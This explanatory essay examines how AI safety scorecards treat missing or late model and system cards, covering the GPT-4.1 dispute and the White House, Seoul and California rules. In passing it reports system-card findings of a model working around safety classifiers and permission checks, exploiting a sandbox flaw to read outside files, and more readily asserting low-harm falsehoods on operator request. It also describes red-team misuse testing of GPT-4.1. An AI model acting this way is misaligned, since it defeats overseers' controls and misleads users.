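# Scoring missing or delayed model cards and system cards in AI developer ratings

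## What model cards and system cards are, and who promised to publish them

A model card is a document in which an AI developer describes what a model is for, how well it performs, where it fails, and what the developer did to test and limit its dangers. A system card covers the same ground for a whole deployed product, including the filters, access rules and monitoring around the model. Developers use the two names loosely, so "card" here means either one unless the difference matters. Developers usually publish a card when they release a model. Outside groups that rate AI developers read these cards closely, and many count a late or missing card against the developer. Releases that drew complaints about cards in 2025 include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4.

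### From model cards to system cards

Model cards were originally meant to be only one to two pages long. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released machine learning model should come with one. They complained that buyers and users had almost no information about the models. Commercial face recognition systems, for example, had serious racial and gender biases that came to light only after the systems were in use.

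"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. Its most distinctive requirement is that developers break results down by group. One sample card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labeled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

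Developers of large language models adopted the format. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that Google's document for PaLM 2, OpenAI's for GPT-4 and Meta's for Llama 2 all cite the Mitchell paper. But a chatbot includes more than its model. Meta had already introduced "system cards" in February 2022, arguing that the same image classifier can flag harmful posts in one product and feed recommendations in another, so describing the classifier alone leaves out much of what matters. OpenAI similarly told the agency that a system's effects depend partly on use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and that outsiders can reasonably expect to read about those too.

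Model cards and system cards have no standard contents. NTIA found that Meta listed the sources of LLaMA's training data with percentages, but described Llama 2's only as a "new mix". The agency worried that readers cannot tell whether a developer withheld missing information or did not know it.

### A full card in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable is for general use and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted customers. Anthropic has since moved to version 5.2, and its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, refers readers to a newer card for safety results. The September card is still a fair example of what a leading developer publishes.

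About forty of its pages, the part closest to advertising, report capability tests in coding, mathematics, computer use, office work, health care and the life sciences.

The dangerous-capability tests measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. It concluded that this model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with some stated uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. In the cyber tests, the model showed the strongest overall abilities of any model Anthropic had released up to then.

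Another large part covers safeguards and the model's own conduct, including some unflattering findings. The model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic also found it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the exchanges it monitored internally. The company raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low".

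Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators also tested versions of the model. One was METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic says it uses the outside evaluators' findings in its risk judgments and launch decisions. One outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but still reported it.

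Admissions like these count in the company's favor, but the developer still chooses what to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues, who invented model cards, conceded that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They wanted outside audits and adversarial testing to be used alongside the cards.

### Three jobs of a card

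A card does three different jobs, and a delay damages them unequally.

One purpose of these cards is to inform users and deployers, the businesses that build a model into their own products, at release. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models when an operator's instructions ask it to assert something false that it judges to be low in harm. A deployer would want to know this before building anything, and a card published three weeks after release is too late for a business that adopts the model on the first day. Journalists and critics also need the card at release. Anthropic released version 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and two days later Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, had gone through its card section by section for newsletter readers, under headings that included an accusation of gaslighting over one of the autonomy risks.

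A card also leaves a public record that researchers and regulators can use to compare versions of a model and hold the developer to what it wrote. Mitchell and colleagues' second sample card, for a program that scores comments for toxicity, compares the first version, which performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", with a much fairer fifth version. Lateness does little harm to such a record, but revisions after publication complicate it more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and six days later the company added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, from June, lists corrections dated two days after the original, including to charts labeled with the wrong version of the model. Anyone who grades a card therefore needs to note which version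 of it they read.

The remaining purpose of a card is to make the developer examine its own test results before release. A company that must publish a card at launch has to run the tests, write up the results, and release the model knowing that outsiders will read them. Mitchell and colleagues thought that if cards were a standard part of launches, teams like the one behind the toxicity program might catch such biases earlier. NTIA also lists developer reflection among the benefits it hopes for.

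This job is harder to observe than the other two, and the case for it rests more on reasoning than on evidence. A company can finish its tests, study the results, release the model, and publish the card weeks later because editing was slow. Another company can publish a card on launch day that no executive has read. A late card therefore shows that early users went without information, but it only raises suspicion about what the company knew at launch.

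### What the companies promised

Statutes now oblige some developers to publish safety information, but the older source of the duty is a pair of voluntary promises.

The first dates from July 21, 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Biden administration eight commitments. The sixth concerns reporting. In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

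- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it is responsible to disclose them;
- limitations serious enough to affect where the model is fit for use;
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing, in which people attack the model to find its failures, carried out to judge whether it was fit to deploy.

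Under the first commitment the companies also agreed to disclose their safety procedures in these reports. The text doesn't use the terms "model card" or "system card", but developers have come to keep the promise by publishing these cards. The White House fact sheet issued the same day, which AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) preserves, has a shorter version of the promise. It mentions public reporting on AI systems in general but omits both the words about every significant release and the limit on scope. A critic who quotes only the fact sheet can therefore understate the promise by missing the first or overstate it by missing the second.

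That limit is severe in the July 2023 commitments, which covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Read literally, this requires no report from a company whose new model is slightly weaker than its best rival's. Eight more companies signed in September, when the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison from the industry frontier to the signing company's own most advanced model. It is unclear from the September text whether the first seven companies accepted this change. Neither version defines "significant" or gives a test for "more powerful", and neither addresses models released to the public as a "preview".

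In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found parts of the White House commitments so vague that they questioned whether commitments this general mean much. They also point out that the commitments remained in effect after President Biden's executive order on AI was repealed. Under their own terms, the commitments last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force, and nobody is responsible for declaring when that has happened.

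The second promise came out of the AI summit in Seoul. On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organizations, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. xAI never signed the White House commitments, so anyone who accuses it of breaking one of these two promises over Grok 4 can cite only the Seoul text.

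The Seoul promise is the weaker of the two. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists public reporting of capabilities, limitations and suitable uses among the "current best practices" that the signatories affirm. It does not mention a report for each release or list what a report should contain. In a separate paragraph, the signatories promise public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself when that exception applies. OpenAI reaffirmed its summit promises in February 2025 in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

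The main thing missing from both promises is a date for the report. Their purpose arguably implies publication on release day. The July 2023 preamble describes a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, and includes publishing safety test results in that duty. The reporting commitment is based on the idea that people should understand the limits of the systems they use, which is hard if the report comes out after they start using them. However, the Seoul signatories accepted a deadline for a general safety framework, due by the next summit in France, and could have set one for model reports but did not.

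I think the argument from purpose better explains what the promises were for, but it does not establish a deadline for keeping them.

A developer that never reports on a significant release within scope has broken the White House commitment under any interpretation. Raters who lower a company's score because its card came ten days late are applying their own rule and should state it.

### Why raters use cards twice

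A scorecard is a published rating that compares developers on safety or transparency, using points or letter grades. It is made up of indicators, which are single items such as whether a company discloses its risk evaluations. For their scorecard, Wang and colleagues split the White House commitments into 30 indicators and gave each of the 16 companies that had signed by the time of the study a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. They used only material that the companies themselves had published and that the team had gathered by December 31, 2024. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%.

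Model cards serve in such a rating first as evidence of what a company has done. One indicator is whether a company lets outsiders attack its models before release, and a card that describes those attacks can earn the point. Without the card, the company may score 0 even if the testing took place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that, apart from the reporting commitment, the companies never promised to make their compliance public.

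A rating can also grade whether a company publishes cards at all. Seven of the 30 indicators cover the reporting commitment itself, and on those a missing report counts as a failure even if the company tested its models privately. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting capabilities, which the paper attributes to market incentives. Even OpenAI missed the points for reporting limitations and appropriate uses.

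A company can therefore lose points in both places for one missing card. A score of 0 can mean either that the authors found no document or that they found one with too little in it. None of the seven reporting indicators covers when the report came out.

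## How existing scorecards register a missing or late card

Raters seldom deduct points specifically for a card's lateness. A missing card can still lower a company's grade, usually because raters find no proof that the company tested its model and deduct points for the lack of testing. The size of the drop depends on how the scorecard combines its parts.

### Cards as evidence in the AI Safety Index

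The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The summer edition came out in July 2026.

The institute's staff gather evidence up to a fixed evidence cutoff, which is June 3, 2026 in this edition. Nothing that appears after that date counts. The staff record the evidence on grading sheets with a column for each company. A panel of seven outside experts reads the sheets and gives each company a letter grade in each domain, although not every expert grades every domain. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute turns the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the experts' grades into a domain score, and averages the six domain scores into an overall score.

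The two domains most relevant to cards are Risk Assessment, which covers how a company tests the leading model it currently offers, and Information Sharing, which covers openness more generally.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ |
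| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- |

None of the 37 indicators measures whether or when a company published a card. The ten under Information Sharing include disclosure of system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives its model), a company's record on AI legislation, and its reporting of serious incidents. One indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another covers the Seoul commitments, but the institute defines it as adherence to pledges to develop safety frameworks, which leaves out the Seoul text's weaker language on public reporting.

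The index uses cards as evidence mainly in its Risk Assessment indicator on dangerous capabilities, for which the Future of Life Institute draws on model cards. The indicator's sheet has a row for each of five risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misaligned behavior, and manipulation. For a company with a full card, each cell summarizes what the company concluded and why, and which tests it ran and how. The cell on biological and chemical risk for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, condenses about ten pages of the system card.

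The cell reads "Not Mentioned" where the staff found nothing. All five cells read that way for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, and all three companies got an F in the domain. Z.ai also got an F, although it had published a technical report on its GLM-5 model that included a score on a public cybersecurity benchmark. The institute noted that the score had nothing to do with risk assessment.

xAI did slightly better with a thin card, one that exists but leaves out information a reader needs to judge the model's safety. The card for Grok 4.1 had results on biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and deception, but none on automated AI research. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes", and xAI finished with a D-. Here the difference between some card and no safety results at all was worth roughly one step on the letter scale.

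In their comments, the reviewers also placed Google DeepMind slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI because its model card was less detailed, though all three companies received a C+.

The method reduces the effect of a missing or thin card in two ways. The staff sometimes fill gaps from older documents. For example, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to a safety report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so the institute credited material from that report too. Companies can also fill gaps by answering the survey, as five of the nine did. Much of the sheets' information on outside testing at OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from those companies' replies. The survey helps less with dangerous-capability results, because its questions are mostly about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety frameworks.

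The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety practice, since companies control what they disclose. A reviewer cannot tell from an empty cell whether the company skipped the test or ran it without reporting it.

### Why a late card usually leaves no trace

The index uses snapshot scoring, which counts whatever was public at the evidence cutoff of June 3, regardless of when the company published it. A card published eight weeks after its model's release therefore counts the same as one published on release day. The alternative is release-day scoring, which counts only what was public on the day the model became available.

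A delay therefore matters only if the evidence cutoff falls during it. With two editions a year, cutoffs are about 182 days apart. If release dates are unrelated to cutoffs, a card that is 21 days late has about a 12% chance (21 in 182) of still being missing at the cutoff. For an annual rating, the chance is about 6%. Even then, the delay matters only if the raters chose to examine that model.

Companies also get some warning. The institute sent out its survey on April 20, more than six weeks before the cutoff, so a company that had not published a card had time to do so and be graded as if the card had never been missing.

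A reviewer could still choose to penalize a late card, since nothing stops panel members from using what they already know. The institute also summarizes laws from California, New York and Illinois beside the sheets' indicator on dangerous capabilities. These laws require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they deploy a new frontier model, but the institute offers them as context, not as a grading rule. The Risk Assessment sheets also omit the model's release date and the card's date, which a reviewer would need to apply that standard.

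The same sheets do record other matters of timing, such as whether a company released the same version it had tested. Google gets credit on its sheet for describing how it modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests. The sheets also record that OpenAI's outside testers finished only after the company had put GPT-5.5 into broad internal use. The institute took this up in its published findings, criticizing OpenAI for leaving the period of internal use largely unassessed. Reviewers seem to react to timing when they can see it, so adding the two missing dates to the sheets might change some grades without any new indicator.

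This method has been fairly stable. The institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from its Winter 2025 edition, and the two new ones cover safety incidents and military use rather than cards.

### How far one lapse can move a grade

If a reviewer lowers a company's grade in one domain because of a missing or late card, the overall score falls by the size of the cut, multiplied by the share of that domain's reviewers who make it, divided by six for the six domains. Neighboring letter grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart. For example, if one of five reviewers lowers the grade by 0.4, the domain score falls by 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08, and the overall score falls by 0.08 ÷ 6, or about 0.013. The number of reviewers varies by domain. With all seven, the overall score would fall by less than 0.01.

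| What the reviewers do | Change in domain score | Change in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| One of five lowers one domain by 0.4 | -0.08 | -0.013 |
| All five lower one domain by 0.4 | -0.40 | -0.067 |
| All five lower one domain by a full letter | -1.00 | -0.167 |
| All five lower two domains by a full letter | -1.00 in each | -0.333 |

The third row describes a severe reaction, in which every reviewer lowers a company's grade from, for example, a B to a C over one document. This reduces the company's score by 0.17 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Anthropic would still have finished first, and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind.

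A missing or late card might lower one company's headline grade and leave another's unchanged, depending on how close each company's score is to a grade boundary. The published scores fit a rule under which a company receives a letter grade only when its score reaches that grade's value. For example, the results table gives OpenAI a C for its 2.28 because a C+ starts at 2.3, although the report's text once gives it a C+. Google DeepMind's 2.01 was barely above the 2.0 it needed for a C, so a single-step cut by one reviewer could have lowered it to a C-, depending on how the institute rounds. Anthropic would have kept its C+ even if all five reviewers had made the full-letter cut.

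The deterrent is weakest for the lowest-scoring companies. xAI's D- in Risk Assessment means its domain score was at least 0.7 but below 1.0. If xAI had published no card for Grok 4.1 and its domain score had dropped to zero, its overall score would have fallen from 0.65 to about 0.5, and its grade would still have been an F.

Averaging is reasonable in an index that also covers whistleblowing, military contracts and plans for controlling future systems, because one document shouldn't change the score much. A company that tests carefully but publishes late is also probably safer than one that reports on time but did very little testing. But the amount of dilution depends on the number of domains and reviewers, which the institute chose for other reasons, and not on a judgment about how serious a lapse is.

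A rating can also hurt a company apart from its grade. In a two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says it aims to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies come under pressure to protect their reputations. A row of cells reading "Not Mentioned" may embarrass a company more than a loss of 0.013 does. Research in an older field offers some support for this. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, which found that the 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, a scorecard of telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights, helped social movements by giving them information that was easy to read and newsworthy. But a late card leaves no "Not Mentioned" cell, because the staff fill it in as usual once the card is out.

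### Points for what a card contains

Other raters count yes-or-no points, which makes it easier to see how a document affects the score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and researchers at MIT and Princeton, scores 13 companies on 100 transparency indicators. Foundation models are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many products. The index first appeared in 2023. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 41. IBM ranked first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

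A developer can publish a long card on time and still earn none of these points. One indicator covers basic information about the model, including its input and output types, size, components and architecture. Google and OpenAI publish cards, but neither earned that point or any other in the group of indicators on model information. Amazon, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI also earned none. Input and output types are usually obvious to anyone who uses a model, so the likely obstacle is size and architecture, which developers of closed models tend to keep secret.

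A company can also make up for a missing card by disclosing the information in the transparency report that Stanford CRFM asks each company to prepare, which addresses the indicators. Seven of the 13 companies prepared one. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team gathered the information itself and used an AI agent to look for material it had missed. Those companies' scores depend much more on public documents such as cards. A missing card should therefore lower a company's score most when the company also declines to prepare a report.

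A company can decline to submit a report to the index and still rank well. Anthropic, which publishes long cards, submitted no report but placed second among the six companies that the index has scored in all three editions. xAI also submitted no report and came last. Anthropic's cards may not explain the difference, because the 100 indicators also cover training data, usage and accountability, and a company's total does not show which documents earned it points.

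Year-to-year changes in the total are also a poor guide to lapses. The average fell by 17 points from the 2024 edition, but the team had replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy, so that a disclosure now has to be useful to count. Mistral dropped 37 points between an edition for which it wrote its own report and one for which the team wrote it. That drop may reflect both worse disclosure and the loss of Mistral's help with the report.

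Each indicator is worth one point out of 100, so a company without a card loses one point for each indicator that only the card would have satisfied. The annual total doesn't show whether a company published the information in time for its first users or months later.

### Yes-or-no scoring of a promise

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments comes closest to grading cards directly, because one of the eight commitments was to publish reports. The seven indicators for that commitment cover capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. A report that covers only capabilities earns one of the seven points, with no partial credit within an indicator.

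Two authors independently scored every company on every indicator, each giving a source and a quotation. Even with the documents in hand, they agreed on only 363 of the 480 yes-or-no scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. They attributed the disagreements partly to vague wording in the commitments and partly to how much the companies' documents vary in detail.

Each of the 30 equally weighted indicators is worth 3.3 percentage points, about the same share of the scale that a company would lose in the AI Safety Index if all five reviewers lowered its grade in one domain by a full letter. OpenAI, the top scorer, earned 25 points, including five of the seven for reporting. Without any public report, it would have earned 20 points, and its score would have fallen from 83% to 67%, level with Amazon and Meta. If its reports were also the only evidence of its red-teaming (adversarial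 testing), it would have lost three more points, falling to 57% and sixth place.

No company fell that far because it lacked a report, since all 16 earned the point for capabilities and all but Apple earned the point for unsuitable uses. Four companies scored above 70%: OpenAI, Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, or four points.

Wang and colleagues also used snapshot scoring, with a cutoff of December 31, 2024. A company that released a model in March and reported on it in December would get full credit, while one that released a model in mid-December and reported on it in early January would get none for that report, despite the shorter delay. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a related unfairness to Apple, which signed only in July 2024 and so had far less time to produce documents than the companies that signed in 2023.

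Unlike the AI Safety Index, the study excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. This gives each company control over its own score, which the study presents as fairer, but it also means that a newspaper investigation into a missing card can't lower a score. The Future of Life Institute does use journalism, so its reviewers could in principle learn of a well-reported lapse even after the company has published the card.

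### Two trackers with narrower reach

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what leading companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks from AI. The Future of Life Institute lists the project's last update as September 15, 2025, so its assessments don't reflect later releases, with or without a card. The staff of the AI Safety Index took over its list of companies' safety research and added newer work, but that list covers research papers, not the cards that accompany releases.

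The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs the Seoul Tracker, which tracks how well companies have kept the Seoul commitments. Those commitments call for a published safety framework but not a report for each release, so a tracker that sticks to them has little basis for marking down a company that publishes its framework and then releases several models without cards.

The three ratings with full published results compare as follows.

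| Rating | What gets a score | Dates that matter | Effect of a missing card | Effect of a late card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A company, by domain | Evidence to June 3, 2026 | Indirect: empty cells, then reviewers' judgment | None by rule if published by the cutoff |
| Stanford CRFM | A company, on 100 indicators | December 2025 edition | Indirect: lost points, unless the company discloses elsewhere | Not visible in the annual total |
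| Wang and colleagues | A company, on 30 indicators | Evidence to December 31, 2024 | Direct on up to seven indicators, indirect on others | None if published by the cutoff |

### One flagship stands in for every release

All three ratings score companies, but any obligation to publish a card applies to individual releases, so raters often pick one model to represent each company. Wang and colleagues used each company's flagship as of December 31, 2024, meaning the model they judged most prominent or capable. They chose flagships because the September 2023 version of the commitments refers to a company's most advanced model, and because companies build most of their AI products around their flagships.

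Even so, the promise covered every significant release within scope, and the authors accept that models other than the flagship may count as significant. A company that released six such models and documented only the flagship could earn the same seven points as one that documented all six. The authors also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so failing to document another model would not obviously cancel the points for a well-documented flagship.

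Flagship models also change while the raters are at work. In its Risk Assessment sheets, the summer 2026 AI Safety Index judges xAI on its card for Grok 4.1, dated November 17, 2025. The sheets on watermarking and privacy refer to Grok 4.2, and the safety benchmarks, most of which the staff collected in May 2026, are for Grok 4.3. For Alibaba and Z.ai, the Risk Assessment sheets cover one version and the benchmark tables cover a newer one.

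The Risk Assessment sheets do not record whether xAI published cards for Grok 4.2 or 4.3. If it did, the reviewers graded xAI's testing on outdated evidence. If it didn't, xAI had released two newer models without cards and still received a grade based on an older document. The second possibility is worse for a rating, because a company that stopped publishing cards would keep the credit from its last one until the raters insisted on assessing a newer model.

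The flagship rule can also work against a company. Anthropic ran controlled trials on Claude Opus 4.6 to measure how much the model helped people with dangerous biological work, but did not repeat them for Opus 4.7. The Future of Life Institute noted the earlier trials on the sheet but still reported that no company had conducted such trials on the flagship models it selected. Yet the institute counted Google's older safety report toward Gemini 3.1 Pro because the newer card referred readers to it.

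The summer 2026 Risk Assessment sheets do not grade any of the releases that started the argument over cards in 2025. By then the institute was assessing Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.1, and the sheets have no separate cell for how Google, OpenAI and xAI handled the cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.

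## Which releases are owed a card

A rater can call a card missing only if the developer owed one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and disputed that it owed one.

### The GPT-4.1 release

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, along with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. At first, customers could use the models only through the API, which lets other companies' software call a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reported large gains over GPT-4o, its older general-purpose model. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real code, rose from 33.2% to 54.6%. OpenAI also said it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview in the API that July because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks and much cheaper.

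The GPT-4.1 announcement had pages of benchmark results but no safety report. OpenAI said the model was "not a frontier model" and would get no separate system card.

CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes tests run that month by SplxAI, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the instructions they had written for a financial-advice chatbot running on GPT-4o, including 11 security rules. Over more than 1,000 simulated cases, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. New instructions written to OpenAI's guidance worked better, but took the team four to five hours. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, expected many businesses to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI had marketed it as a kind of successor to GPT-4o.

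A security-testing firm ran this test on a single chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous GPT-4.1 was overall. But a business about to swap one model for the other would have wanted to know the result, and would have looked for it in a system card.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a narrower complaint just after OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. He objected that OpenAI had not been clear about backing off a commitment. He accepted that people can disagree about whether fine-tuned models (existing models given further training) need testing, and he would rather a company drop a commitment than keep it and ignore it.

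On May 14, OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers. It also replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users, including those on the free plan, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reposted, OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a specialized model" for coding and following instructions.

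OpenAI introduced a public page of safety test results at the same time, the Safety Evaluations Hub. eWeek reported these scores for GPT-4.1, where 1 is the best possible:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | How often the model avoids producing unsafe material | 0.99 |
| Human-sourced jailbreaks | Resistance to attacks that human testers wrote | 0.96 |
| StrongReject | Resistance to the most effective tenth of known attack techniques | 0.23 |
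| SimpleQA | Accuracy on short factual questions | 0.40 |
| PersonQA | Accuracy on questions about people | 0.63 |

The StrongReject score was lower than those of GPT-4o mini and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The factual scores were unremarkable among the hub's models, which scored from 0.09 to 0.59 on SimpleQA and from 0.17 to 0.70 on PersonQA, according to a separate eWeek article.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) describes the results as a subset of the company's safety tests and advises people to read them alongside its system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. The hub's four categories were disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model puts the operator's instructions above the user's. None measured whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

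### OpenAI's argument

When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI pointed to two texts. One was the new Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on releases that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards do not address. The other was a 2023 blog post with the text of the White House commitments. Together with the remark about frontier models, they suggest this argument:

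1. OpenAI owes system cards only for frontier models.
2. GPT-4.1 was not one, and it added no severe risk that existing safeguards did not already cover.
3. So OpenAI owed no card for it.

The first premise poorly describes what OpenAI does. CyberScoop notes that the company had published safety reports for earlier fine-tuned models. In the same week as the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* covered both a small model and a large one. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* documented an update whose safeguards were largely the same as GPT-5's. OpenAI could reply that it sometimes publishes more than it owes, and that cards from after April 2025 don't show what its policy was then. That fairly answers a charge of breaking a rule, but it leaves customers unable to predict which models will come with a card.

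The second premise has a bigger problem, because OpenAI had published a card in a very similar situation less than two months earlier. In the system card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reported that its tests had found no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. In the card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI likewise concluded that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI used both cards to publish its finding that the risk was acceptable, but with GPT-4.1 it treated a similar judgment as a reason to publish no card, so outsiders could not check that judgment.

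"Risk" also has two meanings in this dispute. OpenAI meant severe harms, and SplxAI's findings don't contradict what it said about those. SplxAI was testing for ordinary misuse of a business chatbot. The White House commitments also cover that kind of misuse, since they call for reports on limitations and adversarial testing.

Those commitments apply to "significant" public releases within scope. OpenAI's launch post called GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI". But OpenAI's 2023 post *Moving AI governance forward* repeats that the commitments cover only models stronger than the "current industry frontier", and GPT-4.1 was below that level in OpenAI's own results. It scored 48.1% on a competition mathematics test, against 87.3% for o3-mini, and scored lower than GPT-4.5 on a test of following instructions over several turns.

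The word "current" is ambiguous. GPT-4.1 was out of scope if "current" means the frontier on the day of each release, but in scope if it means the frontier in July 2023, when the companies signed, because the model then had to beat only GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The first reading is more natural, since under the second almost every new model would eventually count.

OpenAI can therefore reasonably deny that it broke its White House promise, but it has a much weaker defense against the charge that it departed from its own practice. A rater who marks OpenAI down for GPT-4.1 should say which charge the lower score reflects.

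### Possible triggers

A rater who doesn't want to leave the decision to the developer needs a trigger, a test that decides which releases require a card.

Requiring a card only for models that the developer labels "frontier" is the easiest rule to apply, but it lets a company exempt itself. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 to customers as a significant step forward, but told people asking about safety that it was "not a frontier model."

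Requiring a card when capability rises seems closer to what matters, but the size of the gain depends on which model is used for comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 points but o3-mini by only 5.3. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, an outside review, praised the mini version's practical value most. A capability trigger would also miss a model that is no more capable than the last one but easier to misuse.

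Lawmakers have preferred thresholds based on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Developers know this number, but outsiders usually have to guess. *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a likely range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The main legal threshold, 10^26, lies inside that range. Compute is also an imperfect guide to importance, since OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 took less of it than the model before it (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*).

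Anyone can check whether a release is publicly available, but requiring a card for every public release would cover far too many changes. For example, no new safety report is needed for a January 2026 change in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which revised the standing instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational.

One way to exclude such small changes is to require a card at deployment and an update only if the developer substantially modifies the model. Anthropic has endorsed this approach, but deciding which modifications count as substantial is difficult.

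### The California and New York definitions

California's SB 53 combines three of these triggers. The statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a transparency report when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A model card or system card that contains the required information meets this requirement.

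The definitions, also on Counsel Stack, settle most of what this covers:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
- To *deploy* a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count.
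- A *large frontier developer* is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

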